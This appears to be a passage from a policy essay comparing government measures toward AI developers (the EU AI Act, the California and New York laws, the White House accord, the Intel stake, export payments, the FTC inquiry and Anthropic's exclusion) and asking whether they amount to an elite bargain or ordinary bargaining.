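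*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the commission is also investigating METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The commission may want METR mainly as a witness. But the accord depends on independent auditors, and an auditor that fears the government may become more cautious about what it publishes.

### Laws that apply to every developer

Some governments regulate AI developers without making deals with them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge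 fines in the EU's courts.

The EU also has a voluntary code, but unlike the White House accord, it has a binding law behind it, the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still obey the act and can show that it complies in other ways.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states impose their strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups don't have to pay for the compliance staff that Google can afford.

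General laws also leave officials some discretion. The European Commission can classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, and a state attorney general chooses which companies to sue. But companies know the rule in advance, and a judge can check an official's decision against it.

In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge the state laws and tied states' eligibility for broadband funding to their AI laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*. The administration argues that companies cannot easily follow different rules in every state. A single federal law would solve that problem and still be a general rule. Removing the state laws without passing a federal one would leave the accord and individual deals in their place.

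### The four questions applied

| Measure | General rule or individual deal? | Can officials withdraw it at will? | Will a court enforce it? | Open to newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Individual deal | Not the shares | Yes, as a contract | No published terms |
| 15 percent of chip sales to China | Individual deal | Yes, through the licence | Doubtful | By negotiation |
| Chip tariff of 2026 | General rule with broad exceptions | The president can change it | Partly | Yes |
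| Exclusion of Anthropic | Decision about one company under a general law | The department can lift it | Two courts disagreed under different laws | Yes, for rivals that accept the department's terms |
| White House accord | Promises by six companies | Yes, and companies can leave | No | Unclear |
| FTC inquiry | General law, targets chosen by officials | Yes | Yes | Does not restrict entry |
| EU AI Act | General rule | No | Yes | Yes |
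| California and New York laws | General rule | No | Yes | Yes, with lighter duties for small firms |

In the United States, the president and his departments made the individual deals, while legislatures passed the measures that officials can't withdraw. We would partly expect this, since presidents act faster than Congress. But Congress has also passed no general law on advanced AI, so companies that need something from the federal government have to bargain for it.

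### An elite bargain or ordinary bargaining

A critic could see a dominant coalition taking shape. The government owns shares in a chipmaker, earns income from chip exports, and is helping a small group of companies write standards for their industry. The developer that refused the government's terms lost its defence work, while eight others got access to classified networks. The officials who buy from the companies, investigate them and collect their incident reports sit on one task force under the president. The president is also trying to weaken state AI laws, the main American rules that do not depend on his goodwill.

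Nvidia agreed to pay the US government, Intel gave up shares, and neither went to court. This would fit the prediction that the people who command force will be the senior partners.

A defender of these deals would answer that governments have always bargained with strategic industries. In 2009 the American government took about 60 percent of General Motors in a rescue, and it had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. Armies routinely reject suppliers. The accord grants no privileges, and two of its signatories faced subpoenas within weeks. Anthropic sued the defence department and won one of its two cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, so the president's allies in Congress did not always do what the industry wanted.

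Both readings can explain the subpoenas. A ruler might occasionally investigate members of a protected coalition to keep them obedient, though we would otherwise expect the government to leave them alone. To tell the readings apart, we can check whether the FTC treats companies according to safety or politics. If it closes its case against one company after a political favour and pursues another with a similar safety record, the critic's reading becomes much stronger.

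The evidence on newcomers favours the defender for now, because none of these measures stops anyone from founding an AI company, raising money or releasing a model. The high cost of compute is a much bigger obstacle for them than anything the government has done. The critic's case is strongest on the export payments and the exclusion of Anthropic, where companies could get something valuable only on terms that officials set.

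### A record of under two years

One president made all of the American deals, so, as with his orders against law firms, it is unclear whether the practice will outlast him. The next administration could sell the Intel shares and publish the rules for export licences, or it could keep the shares and its discretion over licences. The president who returned General Motors to private ownership had arranged most of the rescue himself, and that is easier than giving up an advantage built by an opponent.

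Court cases are also incomplete evidence, since they omit companies that feared the government and changed a contract, dropped a criticism or stayed out of a market instead of suing. Anthropic could afford to fight two cases at once, but a start-up with one large federal customer probably could not.

It is also too early to know how the accord affects companies outside it. If its standards favour the six signatories, the first sign would be smaller companies leaving the market or selling themselves to larger ones, which could take years and would be hard to separate from the effect of chip costs. Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed, offer a quicker but rough comparison. If they keep winning federal contracts and permits as easily as the signatories, then signing isn't a condition of doing business with the government. If they sign later, it will matter whether the standards persuaded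 them or whether they had begun to lose contracts.
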